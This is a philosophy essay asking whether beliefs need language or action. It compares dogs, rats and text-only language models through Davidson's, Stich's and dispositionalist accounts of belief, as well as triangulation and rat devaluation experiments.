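# Can language without action ground belief? Animals, language models and thinkers who cannot move

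## What a belief is, and what speech and action have to do with it

A belief is the state of taking something to be true, for instance that it is raining. Philosophers count very ordinary things as beliefs, and the examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) include that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. People can believe something without thinking about it, and they still believe that Paris is the capital of France while they sleep. Belief is the standard example of a propositional attitude, a mental state whose object is a proposition, which is something that can be true or false. Wanting and doubting are also propositional attitudes, and a person can take any of these attitudes to the same proposition. The difference between them matters. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) points out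 that an AI system that believes an earthquake has happened is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

A dog that waits by the door at six o'clock seems to expect somebody home, and it has never said so. Early language models were the reverse case. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, could produce a page about dogs waiting by doors, and producing text was all it could do. People credit the dog with beliefs because of what it does. If anything earned GPT-3 the same credit, it was the text. Either of them might lack something that belief needs, the dog because it has no language and the model because it did not act. (The model had no eyes either, which complicates the comparison.)

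### Three theories of belief

Dispositionalism is the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel (2022) defends it with an example in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*. You believe there is beer in the fridge if you would go there when you wanted one, say yes if asked, and be surprised to find none. What happens in your head to produce these dispositions is a separate matter. You can also have a disposition that is never triggered. In a passage quoted in Hoek's *Ramsey on Partial Belief*, Frank Ramsey compared belief in this respect to poison. Arsenic is poisonous because it would kill anyone who ate it, even if no one ever does.

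Older dispositionalists counted only outward behavior, so their account fails for people who hide what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong and keeps quiet. Later dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, also count private reactions, such as the disapproval the Muscovite feels or the conclusions he draws. Including these reactions matters for anyone who cannot move, because such a person is still disposed to think and feel things.

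Interpretationism is the view that a being has whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of its behavior. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, quote a short version from Goldstein and Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Suppose a woman boards up her windows, makes some phone calls and stocks up on provisions. These acts look unrelated until you suppose she believes a hurricane may be coming. For Daniel Dennett, her belief is nothing more than the pattern in her behavior that this supposition reveals. He accepted the odd-sounding consequence that a good enough chess machine has beliefs too. Donald Davidson, the other leading interpretationist, thought the behavior had to include speech, and so denied that animals and infants have beliefs.

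Representationalism is the view that a belief is an internal state that represents the world and plays a certain role in reasoning and action. To believe there is beer in the fridge is to have a stored representation with that content, ready for use when you are thirsty or someone asks. Schwitzgebel, who opposes this view, thinks it is probably the dominant one. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold it, stress in *Against dispositionalism* (2017) that such representations operate inside the mind and often have only remote connections to behavior.

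Action still matters, though, because a representation that nobody could use to work out how to get what they want would hardly count as a belief. Fred Dretske, also a representationalist, set further conditions on belief. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's field and guide them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. Dretske was willing to call this representation of a sort, but he thought belief required a whole collection of such systems, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behavior.

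Suppose an alien named Rudolfo comes to Earth, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like someone who knows that a field goal is worth three points, but nothing inside him resembles a stored representation. A dispositionalist or an interpretationist can still say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist has to deny that he believes it, or else deny that anything could behave like Rudolfo without representations. The opposite case would be a thing that has the right representations but never acts on them, and some people think that a text-only language model comes close.

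Many philosophers prefer to call themselves functionalists, meaning that they identify a mental state by its typical causes and effects. For a belief, the causes include looking at something in good light, and the effects include actions and assertions. Dispositionalists define belief by its effects alone, but the causes are worth considering too, because a being can be cut off from the world in either direction. World contact is causal interaction with the things a belief is about, inward through perception or other people's reports, and outward through action.

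### Stalnaker's definition and Ramsey's map

Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief, from 1984, comes as one half of a pair. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, use it to state dispositionalism. Put in the second person, it runs:

- You desire that P if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about, supposing your beliefs were true.
- You believe that P if you are disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy your desires, supposing P and the rest of your beliefs were true.

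Each half mentions the other, so one has to solve for both at once, as with two equations in two unknowns. The "supposing" clauses are needed because false beliefs also guide action, though badly. Someone who walks out onto a pond, wrongly believing it has frozen solid, acts in a way that would have got them across if it had.

Ramsey had made a similar point in 1929. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey*, he called a simple belief "a map of neighbouring space by which we steer". He treated general beliefs, such as that all men are mortal, as rules instead, because an infinite map would be no help in steering. On his account, a chicken that avoids a kind of caterpillar after a bad experience with one believes that such caterpillars are poisonous. He held that a belief in an animal without language is a disposition to act, and that words are involved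 only in the beliefs of creatures that have them.

The picture of belief as a map we steer by is a good one partly because it fits both views. A map can be right or wrong about the ground, as representationalists want, and somebody steers by it, as dispositionalists want. A text-only model raises more or less the question of whether a map that nobody steers by is still a belief.

### Taking an umbrella

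Different pairs of beliefs and desires can produce the same action. If a woman takes an umbrella when she leaves the house, the most natural explanation is that she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry. She might also believe the sun is fierce and want shade, or believe the umbrella is her neighbor's and want to return it. She might even think it will stay dry all day and want to stop her father worrying. The same belief can also lead to different actions, since a neighbor who firmly believes it is raining may like getting wet and go out without an umbrella.

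Fixing the topic does not help much. Suppose we know the umbrella is about rain and only ask how strongly she believes in it. Let *p* be her degree of belief that it will rain, from 0 to 1. Let *W* be how much she would mind getting wet, and *C* how much she minds carrying the umbrella. Going without it costs her *W* with probability *p*, so she does better to take it when

$$pW > C, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C}{W}.$$

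If she is wearing a silk suit, and *W* is twenty times *C*, she takes the umbrella at anything above a 5% chance of rain. In an old raincoat, with *W* only 1.25 times *C*, she bothers above 80%. An onlooker who sees the umbrella and knows nothing about the suit has learned very little about *p*. (The sum also takes for granted that she believes umbrellas keep rain off.)

Roderick Chisholm raised this sort of objection in 1957 against attempts to define belief by outward behavior. It works against anyone who tries to list the acts that go with a belief without mentioning desires. Stalnaker mentions them, so the objection doesn't refute his pair. But nobody can infer the belief from the one act alone. In practice people watch many acts, in varied circumstances, and look for a belief that fits them all. If the woman also brings in the laundry and shuts the car window, the theory about her father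 starts to look less plausible. Smolin and Wilder do much the same with language models. They infer a degree of belief from a model's answers to some questions and check how well it predicts the answers to others.

Speech alone doesn't settle what a speaker believes either. Someone who says "It is raining" may believe it and want to inform you, or may equally think it is dry and want to put you off a picnic. The interpreter must also work out what the speaker means by the words. Chalmers recounts David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, which starts from all the physical facts about a man called Karl and solves for his beliefs, desires and meanings together. Davidson's version, a year older, allowed the interpreter only behavior. A text-only model is therefore unusually hard to interpret, because words are its only behavior.

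### Is action part of belief, or a sign of it?

Suppose somebody has watched the woman long enough to be sure that she is disposed in every way to act as if it is raining. Those dispositions may be what her belief consists in, or they may only be how the observer found out about it. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, while a raised body temperature is the fever itself. The constitutive question is whether action is part of what belief is, and the evidential question is whether action is merely one way of finding out that belief is present.

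If action is only evidence of belief, a being that does nothing might still have beliefs, and something else might settle the question, such as a brain scan or a look at a network's internal states. If a disposition to act is part of belief, a being without one has no beliefs for a scan to find. People easily confuse these positions. Someone who asks "It can't do anything, so how could it believe anything?" could have either in mind, but the inability to act counts against belief only if a disposition to act is part of belief. Otherwise it is at most a reason to say we don't know.

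Even on the constitutive position, a believer needs only a disposition to act. A man tied to a chair can still believe that the house is on fire even though he cannot flee, just as arsenic is still poisonous when it is sealed in a jar.

It is also unclear what counts as acting. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini include verbal behavior, and they read dispositionalists and interpretationists as including it too. If verbal behavior counts, GPT-3 acted constantly, and it differs from the dog in the kind of act it performed. Schwitzgebel is stricter. Intellectualists hold that sincere assent is enough, or nearly enough, for belief, but Schwitzgebel is a pragmatist and holds that one must also live accordingly. His example is a man who argues with real conviction that women and men are equally intelligent, but is surprised when a woman says something clever in a meeting. On Schwitzgebel's view, this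 man is somewhere between believing it and not believing it. A system that can only produce text does nothing else that could be compared with what it says. Perhaps that makes it a half-believer at best, or perhaps it means the pragmatist's test can't be applied.

### What follows if the dog believes

If the dog really does expect somebody at the door, then at least one believer has no language, and language is not necessary for belief. A single case is enough, because the claim that belief requires language is about every believer. Most theories leave room for the dog to have this expectation, according to Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) in *Belief*, a cognitive science encyclopedia article.

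The dog does not show that language is insufficient for belief. That would take a speaker with no beliefs, and the dog has no language. Nor does the dog show that action is necessary for belief, since we would expect to find creatures that both believe and act whether or not action is necessary. Refuting the claim that belief requires action would take a believer with no disposition to act. Action by itself does not look sufficient for belief, if Dretske was right that his bacteria steer without believing anything.

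If a text-only model has beliefs, then belief does not require action, at least if producing text does not count as acting. If it has none, then language is not enough for belief, though the model might lack beliefs because it lacks perception. But people disagree about whether such a model has beliefs, so neither answer can be used as a premise. Dogs and paralyzed people are more useful cases because most of us have firmer opinions about them. It also helps to compare systems that differ in one respect at a time, such as a text-only model and one that also has vision but still cannot act.

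### How a text-only language model works

A text-only language model takes in text and puts out text, with no images, tools or body. It is a neural network, a very large set of simple units with adjustable numerical weights on the connections between them. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain how engineers train one. They start from an enormous body of text, often trillions of words, in the form of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network computes a probability for every token that could come next, given the ones before it:

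$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

After "To be or not to", a well-trained network gives a high probability to "be". During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that follows, slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and goes on to the next example. To write with the trained network, a program picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats.

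This training yields a base model, or bare model, which continues text and does little else reliably. It may well follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper would. A chatbot is a language model set up to hold a conversation. Engineers usually make one by training the base model further on sample exchanges and then on people's rankings of its replies, but it still only produces text. An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. Some of its output goes to a search engine or a program that runs code, and the results come back to it as new input. An agent and a chatbot may contain exactly the same network, with its output used differently. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argues that a chatbot's fluent text is not belief, emphasizes such differences.

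None of this settles whether the trained network has beliefs. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model only predicts tokens, drawn from the fact that engineers trained it to predict them. The training objective helps explain how the network developed, but we have to examine the network itself to find out what it developed into.

Language, perception and action come in different combinations in the cases that bear on the question:

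| Case | Language | Perception | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dog barking up a tree | no | yes | yes |
| Rats, jays, apes and infants | no | yes | yes |
| A chatbot without tools | yes | no | text only |
| A network trained only on records of a board game | notation for moves | no | moves in notation only |
| Patients who cannot move | yes | yes | not at present |
| Imagined thinkers who have never acted | varies | varies | never |
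| Models that take in images as well as text | yes | images | text only |
| Agents with tools | yes | results from the tools | on computers |
| Robots run by language models | yes | cameras and other sensors | with a body |

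## A dog barking up a tree: the argument that belief requires language

In 1972 the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog chasing the neighbor's cat across a yard. The cat runs toward an oak, swerves at the last moment and goes up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm thought that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would almost certainly be right.

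Davidson disagreed. In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) he argued that a creature has no thoughts unless it can interpret the speech of another. He counted every propositional attitude as a thought, so on his view the dog doesn't want to catch the cat either. He did not mean that thinking is silent speech, or that people can only think what they can say. He accepted that we explain and predict dogs quite well by crediting them with beliefs, and that we have no better method. But an onlooker who knew no engineering might explain and predict a heat-seeking missile just as well by supposing that it wants to destroy a plane, even though the missile wants nothing.

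Davidson's case rests on three claims:

1. A belief has a definite content only within a large network of other beliefs.
2. To have beliefs one must have the concept of belief, or of objective truth, and having that concept takes language.
3. An interpreter can only work out a creature's beliefs and the meaning of its speech together.

### What the dog could think about the tree

Davidson added that the oak is older than any other tree nearby. Does the dog believe that the cat climbed the oldest tree? It is hard to know what would settle this. It is usually easier with people, because someone can believe the one thing and doubt the other. Lois Lane believes that Superman is strong and would deny that Clark Kent is, although they are the same man. Philosophers call reports of belief "opaque" because using a different name for the same thing can turn a true report into a false one. In an example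 from Couto (2022), Fido wags his tail because his owner, who happens to be the President of the United States, is home. Few people would say that Fido believes the President is home, but nothing Fido does rules it out.

We could say only that the dog believes, of that tree, that the cat went up it, and leave open how the dog thinks of the tree. Davidson answered that the dog must still think of it in some way, and that the dog could hardly think of it as a tree without many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. He had no fixed list in mind, but he argued that if we looked for such beliefs in a dog, we would soon come to ones we have no idea how to test for.

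Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, raises the same problem for a dog that digs where it saw its master bury a bone. The dog has no idea what bones do in a body. It would ignore the tiny bones of the middle ear, or the collarbone of a blue whale, and it would chew a plastic fake with the right flavoring. We would not say that a person who knew this little about bones, and could not be taught more, had beliefs about them.

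David Armstrong suggested that the dog has its own concepts and that animal psychologists might need generations to find out what they are. Stich replies that even if the psychologists produced a complete list of the shapes, textures and molecules that set off the dog's bone-recognizing behavior, we still couldn't say what the dog believes. "There is a bone here" would still be wrong, and "there is an object here with such-and-such geometry and chemistry" would be worse, since only someone who knew some chemistry could believe that. On Stich's account, this is because we assign content to anybody's beliefs by matching them against our own, and when too little matches, we have no words to report them in.

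Stich thought that our concept of belief doesn't settle whether the dog has beliefs, and he adopted his young son's answer to whether animals do: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." We ordinarily expect a belief to interact with desires, perception and other beliefs in the familiar way, and we expect to be able to say what its content is. The dog's states seem to meet the first expectation but not the second. If we count them as beliefs, we accept beliefs that we can't call true or false. If we don't, we must also deny beliefs to people whose picture of the world differs enough from ours, perhaps including scientists of the distant future.

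Several philosophers, including Colin Allen and Hans-Johann Glock, have objected that dogs know a good deal about trees. A dog knows how trees smell and how to use them to mark territory, which most people never think about. Its network of beliefs about trees may differ from ours and still be as rich in places. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that someone who never studied chemistry can believe that boron is an element while knowing almost nothing else about it. If that counts as a belief, the dog's belief about the oak should too.

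The boron case is weaker than it looks. The person who knows nothing about boron probably knows that an element is a kind of stuff, and that chemists could say more. Their belief about boron has little detail, but they have many related beliefs, and it depends partly on other people's knowledge, which a dog can't draw on. The point about scent seems better to me, because it meets Davidson's requirement of a network by attributing one to the dog. Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, reject both Davidson's and Stich's versions of the argument, and charge the strongest version with over-intellectualizing.

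There is also a gap in the step from networks of beliefs to language. Roskies points out in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that even if beliefs and sentences both have definite contents, it doesn't follow that only creatures with sentences have beliefs. That would require that nothing except language could have definite content, which Davidson never argued. Jerry Fodor held that thinking needs something like sentences, but inside the head, in a "language of thought" that a creature might have without speaking or understanding a word. Davidson conceded that considerations of this kind suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language".

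### Surprise and the concept of belief

His main argument goes by another route. Roskies sets it out like this:

- If a creature has any propositional attitudes, it has beliefs.
- If it has beliefs, it has the concept of belief.
- If it has the concept of belief, it has language.
- So if it has any propositional attitudes, it has language.

The odd step in Davidson's argument is his claim that a creature must have the concept of belief to have any beliefs. He supported it with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. To be surprised, he has to notice that what he believed a moment ago was false, and that is a belief about a belief. Being startled by a loud bang, by contrast, requires no beliefs. Davidson thought that having any beliefs requires having many, and that a creature with that many could be surprised in the way the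 man is.

Malcolm thought the dog could believe that the cat was up the oak but could not be aware of believing it, because only this awareness requires language. Donald Weiss thought even this awareness did not require language. He imagined Arthur, a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth, alone and without language, and learns to work metal. One day a piece of metal stays hard in the fire. Arthur paces about, sits motionless for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much hotter fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised, he had beliefs and had reflected on them. His only objection was that Weiss's description assumed Arthur was surprised.

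But a creature could surely change its beliefs without noticing. When the dog finally sees the cat in the maple, it may simply stop believing that the cat is in the oak. Fellows raises this objection in *Animal Belief* (1998) before defending Davidson, asking why a creature must also monitor its beliefs if events can replace them. The coin example doesn't answer this, because it shows only that surprise requires a belief about a belief, not that every believer must be capable of surprise.

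### Triangulation

Davidson also had to show that having the concept of belief requires language. Beliefs can be true or false, so anyone with the concept must understand that things may not be as one believes them to be. Conversation is enough to show this understanding, he argued, because two people who disagree about where the cat went must both be thinking of the same cat and the same yard. His argument also needed conversation to be the only way to acquire this understanding, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this," and offered an analogy with surveying instead of a proof.

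Someone bolted to one spot can see in which direction a tower lies and cannot tell how far off it is. Now add a second sighting from the other end of a baseline of length *b*. If the two lines of sight make angles *α* and *β* with the baseline, the tower's distance from the baseline is

$$d = \frac{b}{\cot\alpha + \cot\beta}.$$

If the baseline is 100 meters long and both angles are 45 degrees, the tower is 50 meters from the baseline. If the baseline shrinks to zero, the two sightings become one, and the distance can't be calculated. In the analogy, two creatures react to the same object, and language is the baseline between them. Davidson thought that without language, a creature could deal successfully with objects and still have no idea of a world that exists independently of its beliefs.

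Davidson also used triangulation to explain what determines what a thought is about. When a child learns to say "cat", each use of the word has a chain of causes, including the cat, the light coming off it and the pattern on the child's retina. Davidson argued that the word means the cat and not the pattern because the teacher and the child both react to the cat, and to each other's reactions, and the cat is the cause they share.

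Critics have doubted both uses. Montminy argues in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem* that a second creature does not settle whether thoughts are about distant objects or about patterns closer to the body. Ludwig argues in *Triangulation Triangulated* that triangulation helps very little with the problem it is meant to solve. Montminy adds that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be able to triangulate, which a creature that has spent its whole life alone might well be able to do.

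Roskies objects that triangulation does not seem to need speech, since two creatures could just as well do something together with the object. She also objects that before I can use you as my second observer, I must already take you to be part of the world and not merely part of how things seem to me, and so I must already have the idea of objectivity that you were supposed to give me. Davidson could perhaps reply that the idea of another observer and the idea of objectivity arrive together, as he thought they do in children. He would still need some reason to think that they can arise only through speech.

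### Fellows and Beisecker on noticing a mistake

Fellows saw that the reasoning in "Thought and Talk" runs in the wrong direction. Davidson argued that language users have the concept of belief, because interpreting speakers requires beliefs about their beliefs. He needed the converse, that anyone with the concept uses language, and Fellows supplied an argument for it. Anyone with the concept of belief must be able to tell a change in their own beliefs from a change in the world. Sentences help with this because their meanings stay fairly fixed, so a person can compare the same sentence with other people's opinions and with the facts.

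Fellows also defended the claim that believers need the concept of belief. In a world where all red things are round and all round things are red, red and round would still be different concepts, because something could have been red without being round. So a creature that has the concept of a bone must know which things are bones and also have some understanding of which things would be bones and which would not. Fellows takes from Ramsey a method for judging a "what if", in which you add the supposition to what you already believe, change as little as you can to keep everything consistent, and see what follows. Because logicians define consistency in terms of truth, Fellows concluded that a believer must have the concept of truth, and with it the concept of belief.

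I doubt the last step. We need the concept of truth to describe the recipe, but a creature might follow the recipe without being able to describe it, much as people speak grammatically without the concept of a verb.

In a 2002 reply to Fellows, Beisecker argued that a creature can be aware of error in a simpler way that requires no concept of truth. Couto discusses this idea using the example of vervet monkeys. Young vervets often give the alarm call for the wrong kind of threat. The adults seem to correct them and the young improve, which looks a lot like learning that they were wrong. Couto answers on Davidson's behalf that the adults may not be spotting errors, and that the young may only be adjusting their behavior. Davidson thought that correcting a creature does not by itself teach it that it was incorrect, and he compared toilet training to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow.

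The comparison covers too much. A toddler who calls a cow a dog, hears "no, cow" and says "cow" next time has also adjusted its behavior. If adjusting isn't enough to count as noticing a mistake, we need to know what more the toddler does, at what age, and why it has to be verbal. Couto answers that we can never rule out mere adjustment in a creature without speech. That may be so, but it would only show that we can't tell whether such a creature notices its mistakes.

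### Three senses of "concept of belief"

Roskies's main objection is that "concept of belief" can mean different things. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that other people can hold false beliefs, and how they come to hold them. Psychologists look for this understanding with a false-belief test, which checks whether a subject expects someone to act on a belief that is no longer true. On the traditional account, children pass at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe things. If they lack the concept in this sense, the premise that belief requires the concept is false. Some researchers think that infants understand false belief before they can talk, and if they are right, the premise that the concept requires language is false.

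In an undemanding sense, one has the concept of belief if one grasps that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. This sense is closer to what Davidson wrote about coins and truth. But infants and monkeys look longer when a scene contradicts what they seemed to expect. Roskies counts this as surprise, and so as evidence that they have the concept without language. An intermediate sense requires the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and the evidence for that ability is less clear.

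| Sense of "concept of belief" | Do beliefs require it? | Does it require language? |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding that others can hold false beliefs | No, going by two- and three-year-olds | Perhaps, though some infant studies suggest not |
| Grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be | Plausibly | No, if infants and monkeys are surprised |
| Being able to credit oneself and others with mental states | Davidson gave no good argument that they do | Probably not, on thinner evidence |

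The premises all look true only if "concept of belief" has an undemanding sense in the premise that beliefs require the concept, and a demanding sense in the premise that the concept requires language. The premises are then about different things, so it doesn't follow that belief requires language. Roskies thinks the argument seems persuasive only because readers shift from one sense to the other.

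Davidson could have said that the infants are merely startled, which would protect the link with language. But surprise was attractive because an observer could look for it in a creature that doesn't talk. If only creatures that talk can be surprised, the observer learns nothing new from it. Couto notes that in later papers Davidson seems to have dropped surprise and relied directly on the concept of belief.

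### Interpreting a creature that does not speak

Davidson used the example of a woman pulling on both ends of a string to show how much it helps when a person speaks. As with the umbrella, her action alone fits many explanations. She may want to move the string in two directions at once, or she may be testing which arm is stronger. Then she tells us that she wants to break it. But her words help only if we know what they mean, and we can't work out what a stranger's words mean without some idea of what the stranger believes.

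As Fellows describes Davidson's method, an interpreter starts by pairing each utterance they don't yet understand with the circumstances in which people usually make it. The interpreter assumes that the speakers mostly believe what is plainly true around them, and uses those beliefs to work out what the utterances mean. If people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the interpreter supposes that they believe a rabbit is there and takes the word to mean "rabbit". With the dog, we can observe circumstances and movements but no utterances. Any number of sets of beliefs fit what it does, and we have no finer evidence for choosing between them.

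Roskies replies that the claim that belief requires language fits poorly with interpretationism. If a creature has whatever beliefs best make sense of its behavior, the dog's behavior should count, and Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who kept quiet. Foraging animals often make choices close to those decision theory recommends, which looks like a kind of rationality. Language may be the best evidence of belief without being the only evidence. Doctors likewise take a rash as a sign of Lyme disease, even though some people with the disease have no rash and most rashes have other causes.

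Couto thinks most readers have misunderstood Davidson. On Couto's reading, Davidson never denied that animals think, and only held that we could never confirm it. In a 1987 paper about monkeys that cry out at danger, Davidson did write that he was not arguing that they lack beliefs. But "Rational Animals" ends by saying of rationality that "only communicators have it", which is difficult to read as an admission of ignorance. Couto also describes a problem with this reading. Speech is open to rival interpretations too, so if rival interpretations are a reason to doubt whether dogs think, they are also a reason to doubt whether people do.

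Couto takes Davidson to be answering the evidential question, with speech serving as evidence of belief. Most readers take him to be answering the constitutive question and claiming that speech is part of what it takes to have beliefs. Only on this second reading could his argument show that the dog believes nothing.

### A text-only model in place of the dog

If Davidson was right that belief requires language, then a dog has no beliefs, because it has no language. But his claim doesn't settle whether something that does have language also has beliefs. A fluent language model may meet the requirement and still have no beliefs.

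A language model may not even meet Davidson's requirement that a believer have language. For Davidson, having language meant meaning something by one's words and understanding the words of others. He also made the separate claim that speaking in this sense requires belief. If producing good English is enough for having language, the model has it, but whether it has beliefs remains open. Otherwise the model may, like the dog, lack the language that Davidson thought belief requires.

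Davidson's *Representation and Interpretation* (1990) uses the example of a computer with an airline timetable. The computer can report that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30, but it doesn't know this, because it doesn't know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Davidson thought one could add such information, and that a computer would need a great deal of it, along with many desires, to have even one belief. He likewise denied that chess computers really play chess, because a player has to understand winning and want to win.

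A text-only model can explain what flights are, say where Turin is, and add that trees have roots and burn. If it is told that Lois doesn't know that Clark Kent is Superman, it will keep her beliefs about Clark Kent separate from her beliefs about Superman. It does far better here than any dog. But Davidson's network consists of beliefs, and what we can observe in the model is a network of sentences. We can count the sentences as expressing its beliefs only if we have already decided that it has some. On Stich's two tests, the model seems to get the opposite results from the dog. Because it uses our sentences, we can say exactly what its states would be beliefs about if they were beliefs, but it is doubtful whether they interact with perception and desire as beliefs do.

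#### Could it be surprised?

Engineers do have a measure called surprisal. If a network gives the next token *t* the probability *P*(*t*), the surprisal of that token, in bits, is

$$-\log_2 P(t).$$

A token with a probability of 99% has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits. High surprisal is nearer to being startled than to being surprised in Davidson's sense, because it shows that a token was unlikely but not that anything compared an earlier belief with a later one and found the earlier one false.

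A chatbot can also put the contrast into words. If a user tells it that the museum it recommended closed last year, it may write that it had thought the museum was open and was mistaken. That statement has exactly the form Davidson wanted. But people often write such sentences, and a network trained on their text would produce them whether or not it had noticed anything. Arthur's fifteen minutes of stillness were interesting because he had no words to copy. Finding surprise in a text-only model would probably require looking inside the network for a state that tracks what the model took to be true before and after the correction.

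#### Could it triangulate?

In *Turing's Test*, also from 1990, Davidson considered Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test a machine by having an interrogator question it only through typed text. Davidson accepted that if the answers were good enough, thought must be responsible for them, but the thought might belong to whoever programmed the machine. The interrogator can't tell whether the machine itself means anything, because nothing on the screen shows how its words connect with things in the world. Davidson wanted the interrogator to be able to watch the machine respond to things that both of them could observe.

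Pairing utterances with their circumstances fails for a similar reason. For a text-only model, the circumstances of every utterance are more text. If it writes "cormorant", we can record what somebody typed beforehand, but there was no bird to record. We understand the word because people use it for cormorants, so we are borrowing the meaning from them. That may be all right, since a child also takes over other people's words, although the child, unlike the model, has seen some birds.

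People have beliefs about many things they have only read about, and Davidson allowed for this. He insisted on causal contact in the most basic cases and thought other beliefs could depend on those. A text-only model has no such basic cases. All its information about squid comes from reports. A person would use what they know about water, animals and size to understand those reports, but the model's information about these also comes entirely from reports. I think the real disagreement is over whether reports can support one another without any such basis, and Davidson's analogy doesn't settle that.

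A model and its user can both respond to the same text. If I paste in a poem and the model and I disagree about its third line, we are both responding to that line and to each other, and either of us can correct the other. This looks like a real triangle, but at most it would give the model thoughts about lines of verse, not about the oak the poem may describe. The people who rank a chatbot's replies during training come a little closer to Davidson's teacher, because they know about oaks and can mark down false statements about them. But the network receives only the ranking and never responds to an oak alongside them.

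Montminy's weaker condition requires only that a thinker be able to triangulate. A text-only model as it stands can't do so with oaks. The same network might if someone attached a camera, but it isn't obvious that we should credit it with that ability now.

If Roskies is right that triangulation does not need speech, a dog playing with its owner is a fairly good candidate for it. When the owner throws a ball, both watch the ball and each other. If the owner only pretends to throw, the dog looks up. They have an object in common and something like a correction, which is everything in Davidson's triangle except speech.

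## Rats, jays, apes and infants: belief credited from behavior alone

A dog that looks up when its owner only pretends to throw a ball seems to expect a ball in the air, but it might just have a habit of looking up whenever an arm swings. We can't tell which from one glance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* notes that sophisticated-looking behavior often has a simple cause. For example, some ants carry their dead out of the nest in response to the smell of oleic acid, a chemical that dead ants give off. This looks like hygiene, but the ants will also carry out a live ant if someone dabs the acid on it.

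Starzak and Newen use the ant to explain what sets belief apart. We can roughly predict what an ant will do once we know it has smelled the acid, but we can't predict whether a person will take an umbrella just from knowing what they believe about rain.

An animal can learn a lot and still be more like the ant than the person with the umbrella. When a predator walks toward a piping plover's nest, the bird drags a wing as if it were broken, lures the predator away and then flies off. Plovers learn which people are harmless and stop performing for them. But a plover uses what it learns about predators near the nest only to start or withhold this display.

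Researchers can look for further evidence of belief in an animal's behavior. They can make the animal stop wanting something and see whether it stops doing what used to get it that thing. They can let it learn two things on separate occasions and see whether it combines them. They can also change something while it isn't watching and see whether it makes the mistake a false belief would cause, as a nursing robot might by looking in the wrong drawer.

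### Rats and the food that made them ill

A hungry rat presses a lever, gets a food pellet and presses again. Perhaps it wants pellets and believes that pressing brings them. Or perhaps the pellets have merely strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, in which case the rat could keep pressing even if nothing in its head represented a pellet.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell these apart:

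1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received another kind that did not depend on pressing.
2. The experimenters then put each rat off one of the foods by making it ill after eating, with an injection of lithium chloride. For the experimental group it was the food they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

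The rats that had developed an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed the lever less than the others. No food came during the test, so they could not have learned there that pressing now produced food they disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what had since happened to the food. Listlessness from illness cannot explain the difference, because the control rats had been ill too. A later test confirmed that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

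The philosopher Bennett (1991) points out in *How to read minds in behavior* that with animals too, we can't work out beliefs and desires independently of each other. Adams and Dickinson got around this by changing one and leaving the other alone. Nothing in the second step altered the rats' information about the lever, so the drop in pressing must come from a change in something like desire.

Experimenters can also do the reverse. In the procedure that *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes, an animal first learns to press for food, and then the food starts to arrive whether it presses or not. What matters is the difference that pressing makes:

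$$\Delta P = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) - P(\text{food} \mid \text{no press}).$$

Suppose that a press brings a pellet one time in ten and that no pellets come otherwise, so that Δ*P* is 0.1. If pellets start to drop just as often when the rat does nothing, Δ*P* falls to zero. Pressing still pays as often as it did, and the rat may like pellets as much as ever, but there is no longer any point in pressing, and rats press less. (They are also busy eating free pellets, so the experiment needs good controls.)

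Psychologists therefore treat sensitivity to the food's value as the sign of desire and sensitivity to the effect of pressing as the sign of belief. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* reports that rats given MK-801, a drug that can disrupt a memory when an animal recalls it, still responded to a change in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to a change in what pressing did. The drug may have damaged the belief and spared the desire, but the paper also considers a simpler possibility, that what remained was only an attraction to things the rats associated with food.

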